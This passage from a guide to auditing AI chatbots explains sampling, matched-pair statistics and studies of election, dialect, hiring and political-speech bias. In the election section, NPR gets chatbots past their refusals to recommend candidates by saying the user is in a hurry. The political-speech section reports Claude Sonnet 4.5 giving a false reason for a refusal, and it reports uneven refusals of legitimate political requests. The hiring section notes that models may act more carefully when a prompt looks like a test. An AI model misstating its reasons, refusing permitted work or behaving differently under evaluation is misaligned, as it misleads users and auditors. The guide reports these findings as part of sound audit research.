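A model name such as "gpt-5-chat-latest" lets the company replace the model behind it. An auditor can often choose a dated version instead, which makes a test easier to repeat, but cannot be sure that the app uses that version. It is safer to test both the app and the dated version at the same time and record the date.

With only 14 conversations for each combination of model and route, the study could detect a twofold difference but would probably have missed one of a few percent. The simulated user may also not behave much like real people in distress. In one conversation it kept chatting while claiming to be in an ambulance and then in hospital.

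### A dispute over election answers

In autumn 2026, people began to argue publicly about the choice of route. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had commissioned the consultancy Dewey Square Group to ask seven AI services about 63 close races in the US midterm elections. The questions were copied word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions to reflect what voters type. Gardner (2026), the nonprofit's founder, reported results from 151,872 answers in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*.

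In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote contained an outdated or inaccurate fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude gave a wrong or outdated answer to one in three voting questions, Copilot to one in four and ChatGPT to one in ten.

Anthropic objected that part of the research had used an API, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had checked Claude's answers through the API against its answers on the web and found them comparable. Both statements appear in Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR's reporting.

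The objection is reasonable in principle. A model usually has web search through an API only if the tester turns it on, and without search it can give only the deadlines it learned in training. But the Stanford comparison gives no reason to assume the app would have done better, since all three Claude models were less accurate in the interface. That study had search switched off, so it can't show whether the app would have done better with search on.

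Calling the results "comparable" doesn't answer the objection without numbers. If the nonprofit asked 50 questions by each route and got an error rate of 33% both times, the margin of error on the difference would still be about 18 percentage points, so Claude's true error rate on the web might be well below the API's. The nonprofit could answer most of the objection by publishing both error rates for the same questions, along with the number of questions and the dates they were asked.

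In an earlier test, in January 2024, about 50 election officials, researchers and other experts judged five models' responses to voters' questions and rated half the answers inaccurate. The organisers also acknowledged in the Las Vegas Sun that the developer connections they had used don't always give the same answers as the chatbots' web pages.

The route may also matter for another 2026 finding, which resembles the claim about tenants. In three states, 32% of Spanish responses to voting questions were a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. A voter would see a refusal, but an error might come from the testing software or a lost connection, so the auditor should count the two separately and retry failed requests.

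NPR tested five chatbots as well, with three invented voters in New York. All five declined at first to recommend candidates. NPR got past most of the refusals by telling the chatbots that the user was in a hurry, and after two or three prompts every chatbot except Gemini had supplied lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative voter. OpenAI replied that the test was designed to get a particular response and didn't represent how most voters use ChatGPT.

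That objection is to the questions, not to how the test reached the service, and only the companies have good data on what users ask. According to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), about 0.51% of US conversations on Claude's consumer app concerned elections or voting, and people asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01%, which would be roughly one election conversation in 50. NPR's test shows that the refusals are easy to get past, which matters if a company promises never to recommend candidates. The test can't show how many voters get such a list.

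### Answers that depend on who asks

The studies described so far mostly switched personalisation off to get a clean comparison, but customers usually leave it on. In ChatGPT Health they can also connect their medical records, and Pu and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot recreate this through the standard API. They cite a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT tailored health answers to a user's religious identity and failed to recommend immediate care for a pulmonary embolism, a dangerous blood clot in the lung. A test on a blank account would not reveal a fault that depends on the information the service holds about a particular user.

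An auditor can approximate such a customer with an invented account. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether a chatbot gives people who distrust elections different information about voting by mail. They open three accounts with the same subscription. The first two get the same neutral history, and the third gets a history of questions about election fraud. A program then asks all three the same voting questions at the same time, in new chats, with memory on.

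The two neutral accounts show how much answers vary by chance. If they agree on the main facts 90% of the time and the third account agrees with them 89% of the time, the third account's history has made little or no difference. If the third account agrees with them only 70% of the time over several hundred questions, its history has probably affected the answers. With only one neutral account, the auditor couldn't tell ordinary variation from personalisation. Several accounts of each kind would be better, because the company might be testing a new feature on any one of them.

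There is still little evidence on how much personalisation affects election answers. The nonprofit States United tested ChatGPT and Google AI before the midterms for *AI and Elections* and found incomplete and inconsistent answers to common voter questions. In *Intelligence Gaps*, it describes the answers only as "potentially shaped by users' account histories". Members of an MIT team studying the same problem told Hsu, in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, that it was too early to draw definitive conclusions about systematic bias or accuracy because they were still developing ways to analyse the data.

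An auditor who invents a user's history is also guessing at what a real one contains. A real sceptic's account would contain years of recipes, work emails and health worries, not just twenty questions about election fraud asked in one afternoon. The service may also draw on location or other details that the auditor hasn't thought to vary. Telling a chatbot "I am a conservative voter", as journalists often do, tests only how it responds to that sentence, not what it would infer from a person's past chats.

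### Volunteers who shop at the same moment

Auditors who recruit real customers can test a service through real accounts. A price test needs many customers at once because prices can change from one minute to the next. Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, tested the grocery app Instacart this way with the think tank Groundwork Collaborative and the news organisation More Perfect Union. In September 2025, 437 volunteers in four cities took part. In each session, they chose the same store, added the same products to their carts at the same time and recorded the prices.

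The organisations published the results that December. About three-quarters of the products had more than one price, and the highest price for a product was up to 23% above the lowest. At one store in Washington, a dozen eggs had five prices between $3.99 and $4.79. Everyone in a session looked at the same store at the same time, so price changes during the day and differences between stores could not explain the gaps.

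The design couldn't show why a particular volunteer got a particular price. Instacart attributed the differences to random price tests that used no personal data, and Consumer Reports found no evidence that personal characteristics set the prices. But the volunteers differed in many ways, and nobody had assigned them to groups. If 40 people in a session saw five prices, about eight would see each one. With groups that small, even a fairly strong link between price and income could go unnoticed.

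A stronger test would give matched accounts different shopping histories, or repeat the sessions until each volunteer had seen hundreds of prices. If each price were random, everyone should get the higher price about equally often. If the same people kept getting it, the auditor would have good reason to look for a personal cause. But a random test that kept each customer in one price group would produce the same pattern.

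Auditors also can't tell from a volunteer test how many Instacart customers paid different prices, because the volunteers and stores in it may not be typical. Still, the result was clear enough that Instacart ended the price tests later that month. Paying participants gives the auditor more choice over who joins, but it costs more.

### Chat histories that customers hand over

All of these tests require the auditor to decide what to ask. Customers who donate their past chats provide real questions and the answers they received. Donated histories can include months of conversation with memory on, which no invented account reproduces well. They may also reveal faults that the auditor would not have thought to test for.

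Donated chats can't give a reliable error rate because, as with complaints, the customers who provide them may not be typical. Suppose 2% of customers have received seriously bad advice and are five times as likely as others to donate their chats. Then about 9% of donors will have received such advice, more than four times the true share. Donors may also delete embarrassing conversations first, which would hide faults that occur mainly in sensitive ones.

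A donated chat doesn't show what the service would have said to someone else. The auditor can ask the service the same question from other accounts, but the model or the system prompt may have changed by then. Donated chats often contain names and medical details of people who never agreed to take part, so the auditor needs to remove this information before anyone else reads the chats.

### What the rules allow testers to do

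The Stanford researchers note that a company's terms of service may forbid automated browsing even for research. They limited their own requests and published their software with advice to respect the applicable terms and laws. Copying questions by hand, as Kirgis and colleagues did, avoids a ban on automation. Invented accounts can still violate the terms if they forbid false identities or more than one account per person.

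In the United States, the risk of criminal prosecution for breaking such terms has fallen since Sandvig and his colleagues worried about it in 2014. The main law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits unauthorised access to computers. Sandvig helped to bring a case against the government, and in 2020 a federal court ruled that violating a website's terms of service is not by itself a crime under the Act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court decided that people who are allowed to use a computer system don't violate the Act merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. The Court left open whether a contract alone can put part of a system off limits.

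A company can still sue for breach of contract. In 2022 an appeals court found that the data company hiQ had probably not violated the Act by collecting public profiles from LinkedIn. Later that year hiQ lost on the contract claim, partly because people working for it had used false identities on the site. Chatbot customers usually have to accept terms when they open an account, so the contract ruling is more relevant to auditors.

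Companies can also stop an audit without going to court. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting political advertisements through a browser extension volunteers had installed. Unless a law gives auditors a right to access the service, they may do better to ask for permission first. The company will then know which accounts are testing it and could treat them differently, so a few volunteers should ask some of the same questions from ordinary accounts as a check.

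## Matched tests for unequal treatment

A matched test can show why a service treated two customers differently, which prices reported by volunteers and donated chats seldom do. The two requests in each pair are meant to differ in only one feature, such as the language. If one version gets the better result more often than chance would explain, the cause is that feature or something the auditor accidentally changed along with it, and much of the work is ruling out such accidental changes.

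### Building the pairs

Take the shop's refund assistant again, and suppose an auditor suspects that customers who write in Spanish get fewer refunds. The test has six steps:

1. Choose the feature, here the language of the claim.
2. Choose how to signal it. A customer can state a feature outright ("I'm 70"), or a name, a dialect, a language or an account's history can suggest it. Here the Spanish text is enough. If the suspicion concerned Hispanic customers, Spanish would be only a *proxy*, a stand-in for the group, because many of them write in English.
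3. Hold the rest fixed. Both versions need the same product, price and reason for the return, and should be equally long and polite.
4. Randomise the order. A coin toss decides which version goes first, and both go out within seconds of each other in separate new chats, so that a software update can't look like bias.
5. Collect the pairs and record both results, including refusals. If a connection fails, send both versions again.
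6. Analyse the results as pairs, without pooling them into two separate piles.

Signalling through a user's history is the hardest to do without also changing something else. States United compared Google's AI answers in an incognito session with those for an account that had a history of election-sceptic browsing. The incognito session had neither the browsing history nor an account, so either could explain a difference in the answers. An account with a neutral history would be a closer match.

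### Counting the pairs that disagree

The full results behind the earlier example of 200 paired refund claims might be:

| | Spanish version refunded | Spanish version refused |
|---|---|---|
| English version refunded | 90 | 24 |
| English version refused | 6 | 80 |

In 170 pairs both versions got the same result, which says nothing about which language the assistant favours. If language made no difference, each of the other 30 pairs would be as likely to favour Spanish as English, like 30 tosses of a coin. *McNemar's test* gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as 24 to 6. With $b = 24$ and $c = 6$, the test statistic is

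$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{18^2}{30} = 10.8$$

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 5% of the time, and a value above 10.8 about once in 1,000 tests. The auditor can also calculate the coin-toss probability exactly, which gives 0.14% here. The exact calculation is safer when fewer than about 25 pairs disagree.

Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. The assistant approved 57% of the English claims and 48% of the Spanish ones. If these came from two unrelated sets of 200 claims, chance would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time, so the auditor couldn't rule out luck. Some claims are better than others, and matching keeps one language from getting more of the good ones.

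The test shows that the gap is probably real but not how large it is. With $n = 200$ pairs, the net disadvantage of 9 percentage points has a 95% margin of error of

$$1.96 \times \frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n} = 5.2 \text{ points}$$

The true gap is probably between 4 and 14 points. If the auditor had decided in advance that any gap above 3 points matters, they could conclude that this one does.

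All of this assumes that the pairs are independent. An auditor who sends one claim 200 times in each language has 200 pairs but has learned about only one claim. Repeats still show how much the answers vary by chance, but the auditor should first combine all the repeats of a claim into one result.

### Dialect in Amazon's shopping assistant

Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, tested Rufus, Amazon's AI shopping assistant, by hand in the Amazon app. They started with 30 questions that Amazon had published as suggestions or as examples of what shoppers ask. A program based on linguists' records of grammar rewrote each question in African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English. With the standard American original, this gave six versions of each question. Each version had four forms: as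 written, in lower case, in lower case without punctuation, and in lower case without punctuation and with typos. This made 720 requests in total.

The researchers cleared the chat after each request and noted whether the answer was wrong and whether Rufus expressed uncertainty, for instance by asking for more details. They asked each question only once because repeats had kept producing the same answer. They used paired t-tests, which look at the average difference within pairs, and corrected for the number of comparisons. Rufus gave significantly more wrong answers to questions in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to those in standard American English. It also expressed uncertainty significantly more often for questions in Indian and Singaporean English.

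Many of Rufus's errors can be traced to a missing "to be" verb. Speakers of African American and Singaporean English often leave it out, as in "This jacket machine washable?" Rufus often responded to such questions by searching for other jackets. For questions about a particular product, it failed in 25 of 36 cases (69%) without the verb and in 6 of 108 (6%) with it. Amazon can act on this finding much more easily than on a general finding of dialect bias. But the missing verb can't explain the errors in Indian English, whose speakers usually include it.

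The sample was small. Only six of the 30 questions concerned a particular product, so all 144 of those requests were versions of those six. The program left many of the Chicano English questions unchanged, so the lack of a significant gap for that dialect means little. Because a program wrote the text, Harvey and colleagues present the result as evidence of bias against text in these dialects. That is different from bias against Black or Singaporean customers, some of whom may type to a shopping assistant in standard English.

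When a test uses text by real speakers, the paired versions can differ in more than dialect. A 2024 test of language models compared tweets in African American English with translations by paid online workers. The models associated the original tweets with lower-status jobs and with crime. Harvey and colleagues found that the workers had also made the tweets more formal. In over 10% of pairs, the original contained more swear words than its translation, so a model could have reacted to the swearing rather than the dialect.

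### Checking how much any rewording matters

The lower-case and typo versions in the Rufus audit are *control changes*. They alter the text but not the dialect, so they show how sensitive the assistant is to text changes in general. Adding typos raised the error rate most in the minority dialects, and the assistant still did significantly worse on Singaporean English with typos than on standard English with typos.

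Without a control, an auditor can easily mistake the effect of wording for bias. In 2026, researchers tested six models on a Utah rule under which voters put a four-digit identification number on mail ballots. A ballot without the number can still count if the signature matches. When the question was about the rule itself, 10 of 12 answers mentioned this exception. When the question was about voting by mail more broadly, only 4 of 36 did, though voters would have needed the same information. This difference is larger than most gaps between groups of people.

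For the refund test, the auditor could write two English versions of each claim and send 200 control pairs. Suppose 28 of them get different results, with 13 favouring one wording and 15 the other. Rewording alone then produces different results in 14% of pairs, so the 15% rate in the English–Spanish pairs is not by itself evidence of a language effect. But the English–Spanish disagreements split 24 to 6, while the control disagreements split almost evenly, which still suggests that language affects the results.

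If one English wording had beaten the other 24 to 6, the Spanish result might just reflect an unlucky choice of words. Auditors can guard against this by using several wordings in each language and checking that the gap appears with most of them.

### Election questions in English and Spanish

The Utah example comes from de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a non-profit that researches disinformation. In June 2026 they asked six models 15 ordinary voting questions and 5 leading ones for each of ten US states, in English and Spanish, which produced 2,400 answers. They collected answers from Meta's Muse Spark by hand in the chatbot and from the other five through an API with web search on.

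For the ordinary questions, 71% of the English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of the Spanish ones. About two-thirds of the difference came from answers that got the main point right but left out something a voter might need, such as a deadline. Outdated or wrong answers made up 12% of the English answers and 18% of the Spanish ones. Every model did worse in Spanish. GPT-5.5 fell from 89% to 82% and Muse Spark from 61% to 38%.

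The study asked each question only once and doesn't report how many pairs disagreed, but the totals are enough to rule out luck for the six models together. There were 900 pairs, with about 639 good answers in English and 495 in Spanish. McNemar's statistic is lowest when as many pairs as possible disagree. At most 261 pairs could have had a good answer only in Spanish, because English failed only 261 times. In that case, 405 pairs had a good answer only in English, and the statistic is $144^2/666$, or 31. The six models answered the same questions, so the 900 pairs are not fully independent. Even if they carried only as much information as 150 independent pairs, the lowest possible value would be 5.2, still above 3.84.

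Totals for a single model may not be enough to tell whether a gap between languages is due to chance. GPT-5.5 gave 134 good answers out of 150 in English and 123 out of 150 in Spanish. The probability of a gap that large arising by chance ranges from 0.1% to 9%, depending on how many pairs had a good answer in only one language. If the auditor publishes the results for each pair, readers can calculate the probability themselves.

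A translation can also change the question. In English, the researchers asked whether voters in Michigan can vote by mail and whether they have to request a ballot before every election. The Spanish version has only the first half. This affects only 6 of 900 pairs, so it can't explain much of the gap (0.7 percentage points at most). Some of the leading questions also changed in tone. In English, Colorado is "against cleaning its voter rolls", while in Spanish it refuses to purge them (*purgar*). The auditor can catch most such errors by having another translator put the Spanish back into English without seeing the original. The auditor can also use two independent translations and check whether they give the same result.

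On the leading questions, which contained or hinted at a false claim, the models refuted the claim in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones. An audit that measured only refutations would have missed larger differences in the sources offered. The models directed the voter to an official source in 81% of English answers but only 69% of Spanish ones. About one Spanish answer in six had no links, compared with 3% in English.

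A model can answer the same question differently in two languages, even when the translation is perfect, because it learns from different texts in each. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a study published in *Nature* that May, in which researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. It answered in English that China isn't generally considered one, and in Chinese that this depends on how one defines "democracy".

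The figures for ChatGPT may have improved since June. On October 20, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had voting information available across languages in the US from Democracy Works, a non-profit that compiles it with election officials. Repeating the test with the same pairs would show whether the gap has closed.

### Criticising governments

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) varied the government that a request was about. The Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, sent seven fixed requests to ten models in March 2026, changing only the place and the target. In five of the places, the authorities actively enforce laws against criticising them (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and in the other five they don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). The targets in each place were a high office, a named person,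 an institution and the government in general. The Board sent each version to each model five times and obtained 13,524 answers.

The models refused 14% of requests for a protest flyer or a satirical limerick about the permissive places and 34% about the restrictive ones. Refusal rates did not differ significantly when the Board asked for opinions (41% for both) or for material that depicted or justified violence (94% and 92%).

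The averages conceal large differences between models:

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping but wrote all five against Donald Trump. When it refused one against Turkey's president, it wrote, "This applies to any political figure, regardless of country." The matched requests show that this explanation was false, though someone who saw only that refusal might have believed it.

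Repeats are not independent, so the Board used a statistical model that allows for differences between AI models, places and targets. It estimated that the odds of refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive places, with a 95% interval from 2.75 to 27. The interval is wide partly because the thousands of answers cover only ten places.

A country's name also conveys much more than its speech laws. Taiwan has free speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests for critical material about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. The models may be reacting to general political sensitivity or to the danger that protesters face. The Oversight Board says it can't determine the cause.

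Danger is a particular problem for the flyer request, which began "There is a protest in" followed by the name of the place. The Board worries that models might not help people in Brisbane who want to protest against China or Saudi Arabia. It sent its requests from an Australian internet address, but they described a protest in the country itself, where a flyer could get someone arrested, so some extra caution may be reasonable. A control version that named the same ruler but put the protest in Brisbane would have tested the Board's worry directly.

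Refusals can also leave pairs incomplete. The Board could compare opinions only on requests that models had answered, so models that rarely refuse counted for more. The models were more likely to answer that there were no good reasons to protest when the government was restrictive than when it was permissive. The reasoning mentioned risk in 57% of the 232 such answers about restrictive governments, compared with 12% of the 145 about permissive ones. Many of the answers about restrictive governments may have been warnings to the user rather than support for the regime.

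### Names on résumés

Hiring tests usually signal race and gender through names, as the Emily and Lakisha résumés did, but a name can also suggest age or social class. If every white applicant is called Emily and every Black applicant Lakisha, the auditor can't tell whether the model is reacting to race, to class or to something peculiar about one of the names.

It is better to use perhaps ten names per group, matched across groups for the ages and backgrounds they suggest, and to look at the results for each name. If nine of the Black names do as well as the white ones and the tenth does much worse, the problem probably isn't race. The auditor can also add pairs of names that suggest different classes but the same race. If those pairs show an equally large gap, class may explain the original result.

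Recent hiring tests have found biases in opposite directions. Jiafu An and colleagues, in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), had five models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities. Women got higher scores than similarly qualified men, while Black men got lower ones. The differences could change an applicant's chance of being hired by 1 to 3 percentage points. An auditor who compared only Black with white applicants, without separating men from women, could have missed some of these differences.

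In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks tested LLM hiring decisions for bias. An instruction not to discriminate seemed to remove bias in simple test prompts, but it stopped working when they added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture and an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black over white candidates and female over male candidates.

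The two studies used different models, résumés and instructions, so their results don't show how another hiring tool will behave. The second also shows why artificial prompts are risky. A prompt that contains little more than a name and a question about whether to hire looks like a test of discrimination, and companies train their models to answer such questions carefully. An auditor should use real job advertisements and the instructions an employer would give, and put the name where it would normally appear. Comparing the results with those from the bare prompt shows whether the model is more careful when a request looks like a test.

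### Invented people with everyday choices

AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, make many small decisions that hiring tests wouldn't cover. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for bias in activities from a US government survey of how Americans spend their time. GPT-5.4 wrote scenarios with two reasonable options, such as giving a feverish child medicine or calling a nurse. For each group, defined by race, gender identity or political ideology, it then played 20 invented people and chose an option for each person.

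The researchers found 506 scenarios with a statistically significant gap. Only 25% of the "very conservative" characters filled in the census online, while everyone in the other political groups did. All the non-binary characters made their own name tag instead of taking a printed one. In 20 scenarios with a choice between formal and informal channels, Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose the formal one 40% of the time, compared with 57% for white, Black and Asian characters. They chose it less often in 15 of the 20 scenarios. By the same coin-toss calculation as in McNemar's test, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 4% of the time.

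To keep hints about the group out of the scenarios, two researchers read each one without knowing which feature it tested. If both guessed the feature correctly, they discussed whether to drop the scenario, and they dropped 26 of 40 for this reason. An auditor could use the same check on any set of matched requests.

The 506 cases don't show how common such bias is, because the researchers were searching for it. They began with 804 combinations of an activity and a feature, and if a scenario showed no gap, GPT-5.4 could write up to three more. With four tries at the 5% level, chance alone would produce a "significant" gap in up to 19% of the combinations, or about 150. Most of the cases probably aren't due to chance, though, because when the researchers ran 306 of them on Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max, the groups' choices followed the same order in 93% and 94% of them, respectively.

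But all three models played the same invented people, and the conservative and liberal characters were not matched. A language model had written each character's name, background, personality and preferences. If it described the conservatives as fond of paper, any model might choose a paper census form for them because of that description. The bias would then come from the descriptions rather than from how the tested models made decisions. A stricter test would keep each description and change only the word "conservative" to "liberal".

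Alexander and colleagues also asked 500 US adults which cases most deserved a review. In 8,010 comparisons, participants favoured cases with higher stakes and those in which everyone in a group made the same choice. The size of the gap mattered only for political ideology. When different people judged the same pair of cases, they agreed 53% of the time, barely more than chance.

Participants' explanations suggest a weakness in using the public to choose what to investigate. Some dismissed a gap because it matched their beliefs about the group. When a stranger rang the doorbell in one scenario, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren. One participant objected that this made women look scared, while another thought it was what a woman would do. The name-tag case ranked 276th of 306, and some participants found the non-binary characters' choice believable.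 The researchers recommend including people from the groups concerned and recording dissenting views alongside the ranking.

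## Choosing the questions and how many to ask

The error rate an auditor finds depends heavily on where the questions come from. In February 2026, researchers wrote multiple-choice questions from each day's BBC news and asked six chatbots 150 of them a day for two weeks. The best three got between 93.7% and 95.6% right, according to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*. A month earlier, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested 11 chatbots on 10 false claims. The chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time, according to its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). The two results are compatible because finding a figure in a published article is a different task from rejecting a false claim that is spreading online.

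The *sampling frame* is the list or source from which an auditor draws test questions. A random sample supports claims only about the frame it was drawn from.

| Frame | What a random sample can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The company's usage logs | The error rate for what customers asked in that period | Questions customers have given up asking |
| Public chat collections | The error rate for people who shared their chats | Customers who would never share them |
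| Search queries | The error rate for things people search for | Long or personal questions that people put only to a chatbot |
| Expert lists | The error rate on questions experts consider important | How often anyone asks them |
| Complaints and known false claims | Whether a fault exists, and whether it is still there | How common it is in ordinary use |

An auditor needs the service's own logs to support a claim such as "4% of customers' questions about deposits get a wrong answer", but outsiders rarely see them. The nearest substitute is a public collection such as WildChat, which holds about a million conversations with people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their chats. An auditor can send these people's questions to the current service, but most of the questions date from 2023 and 2024, and people who look for a free chatbot may not resemble paying customers.

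Search queries are more current, and the nonprofit that tested chatbots before the US midterms took its questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions. But autocomplete doesn't show how often people type each question. Unless the auditor can find search volumes and weight the questions by them, a question that a million voters ask counts the same as one that a thousand ask.

Most published audits use lists of questions chosen by experts. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, journalists from European and other public broadcasters judged more than 3,000 answers to news questions. Almost half had at least one significant problem, and a fifth had major problems with accuracy. The first figure applies only to answers to that study's questions, although the summary describes it as almost half "of all AI answers". *Can you trust AI?*, from the British consumer organisation Which?,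 covers topics such as tax-free savings and broadband, where a wrong answer can cost a reader money. That is a good reason to choose a question, even if few people ask it.

An expert list also has to be long enough to include unusual questions. The Open Data Institute (ODI) tested models on questions about British public services and found that the quality of answers varied greatly, with a "long tail" of poor answers that twenty well-chosen questions could easily miss.

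Drawing questions from a list of known false claims finds errors fastest. In a trial described in *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, models made dozens of major errors when they assessed false claims. Full Fact then began a benchmark with a broader set of questions.

### Asking more about what matters, then weighting back

A random sample of ordinary use contains few of the questions an auditor cares most about. Elections come up in about 0.51% of US conversations on Claude's consumer app, so 10,000 random US conversations would include about 51 on elections. Auditors therefore *stratify*, which means they divide the frame into groups, called strata, and draw a fixed number of questions at random from each.

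Suppose an auditor has the logs of a chatbot for tenants. They divide the questions by language and by risk, where a high-risk question is one whose wrong answer could cost someone their home. They ask 400 from each stratum:

| Stratum | Share of real questions | Wrong answers out of 400 | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, routine | 76% | 20 | 5% |
| English, high-risk | 4% | 60 | 15% |
| Spanish, routine | 19% | 40 | 10% |
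| Spanish, high-risk | 1% | 100 | 25% |

In total, 220 of the 1,600 answers are wrong, or 13.75%. But half the test questions were high-risk, compared with 5% of real ones, so customers get wrong answers much less often than that. To estimate the rate in real use, the auditor multiplies each stratum's error rate $e_h$ by its real share $W_h$ and adds up the results:

$$\hat{e} = \sum_h W_h e_h = 3.8\% + 0.6\% + 1.9\% + 0.25\% = 6.55\%$$

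This design gives a less precise overall figure, with a margin of error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for 1,600 questions drawn at random. But a random sample would include only about 16 high-risk questions in Spanish, so the margin of error for that group would be about 21 points. With 400 questions, it is 4.2 points.

An outsider usually has to guess each stratum's share of real use, so it helps to check how much the guess changes the overall rate. If high-risk questions made up 8% of real use in English, and routine ones 72%, the overall rate would rise only to 6.95%. Publishing the rate for each stratum lets readers apply their own weights.

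### How many independent answers

Suppose the chatbot gets 10% of deadlines wrong in English and 15% in Spanish. To plan a test that can detect this gap, the auditor has to accept two risks. A *significance level* of 5% means that if the languages don't really differ, there is a 5% chance of a false alarm. *Power* of 80% means that if the gap is as large as supposed, there is an 80% chance of detecting it. The number of answers needed in each language is then

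$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two error rates. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The square bracket measures how much right-or-wrong answers vary by chance, here 0.09 + 0.1275. Dividing by the squared gap, 0.0025, and multiplying by 2.8² gives 683 answers in each language.

The gap matters most because it is squared, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of answers needed. Detecting a rise from 10% to 13%, the smallest difference that mattered in the claim about Spanish-speaking tenants, takes about 1,770 answers per language. Most audits can't detect very small gaps. In the BBC test, Gemini 3 Flash scored 95.6% and Grok 4 scored 95.0%. By the same formula, an auditor would need about 19,500 questions for each system to detect a real difference of that size, but the researchers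 had 2,100.

Matched pairs reduce the number of questions needed. Suppose the service gets 6% of questions wrong in both languages, 4% wrong only in English and 9% wrong only in Spanish. The error rates are still 10% and 15%, but about 400 pairs are enough, because many hard questions are hard in both languages and cancel out in the comparison. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, can simulate how much this overlap reduces the number of pairs needed. The auditor has to guess the overlap before the test, and a pilot of 50 pairs gives a rough idea.

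### Repeating a question adds less than it seems

An auditor could also ask 137 questions five times each in both languages and get 685 answers per language. As with the repeated refund claims, these would be worth less than answers to 685 different questions.

How much less depends on the *within-question correlation*, $\rho$. It is 1 if repeats always get the same result, and 0 if repeats of a question vary as much as answers to different questions. With $m$ repeats of each question, the auditor multiplies the number of answers by the *design effect*, a correction from survey research that *GYROval* (2026) applies to language models:

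$$1 + \rho(m - 1)$$

For five repeats and a correlation of 0.8, this is 1 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.2. The auditor then needs about 2,870 answers per language instead of 683, or 574 questions asked five times each. This saves 109 questions but requires almost 2,200 extra answers. Even with unlimited repeats, the auditor would need about 547 questions.

If the correlation is only 0.2, the same design needs 246 questions and 1,230 answers. Repeating questions can then be worthwhile, especially if a lawyer has to work out the right answer to each new one. It is also the only way to measure test-retest agreement. To estimate an error rate, though, it usually helps more to ask a new question than to repeat an old one.

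Auditors should also calculate the margin of error from each question's average, as Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends. Treating every answer as independent makes the margin too narrow, by a factor of about two in the example with $\rho = 0.8$.

Questions can form clusters too. Twenty wordings of one question about Ohio's deadline form one cluster, and so do all the answers about one false claim. This limits what NewsGuard's 10 claims can show about false claims in general, however many answers the chatbots gave. The usual corrections for clustering work poorly with fewer than about 50 clusters. *GYROval* points out that models are also clusters when a study draws conclusions about language models in general. With 11 to 20 models, a test designed to have a 5% false positive rate has a rate of 8% to 12%.

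### When no fault turns up

Some faults are so serious that the auditor hopes to find none. Suppose a chatbot answers 300 questions from tenants facing eviction and never tells one to ignore a court date. If the true rate of such advice is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent answers is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

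$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If an auditor finds no dangerous answers in a sample of 300, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of dangerous answers is about 1%. If tenants ask 100,000 questions like those in the sample each month, the service could still give nearly 1,000 dangerous answers. To lower the limit to 1 in 10,000, the auditor would need about 30,000 answers with no dangerous ones among them, and a grader who missed nothing.

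The answers also have to be independent. If the 300 answers came from asking 60 questions five times each, and answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.8, they would give about as much information as 71 independent answers, and the limit would be roughly 4%.

A fault that occurs once in 1,000 answers has only a 26% chance of appearing in a sample of 300. An auditor who suspects that a certain kind of question might trigger the fault should ask more questions of that kind. If the fault doesn't appear, the result covers only that kind of question, though it may be the kind that matters.

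### Many comparisons at once

The tenant chatbot's auditor may want to compare 20 groups of customers with everyone else. If no group really differs, 20 independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Writing down the claims before testing doesn't reduce that risk.

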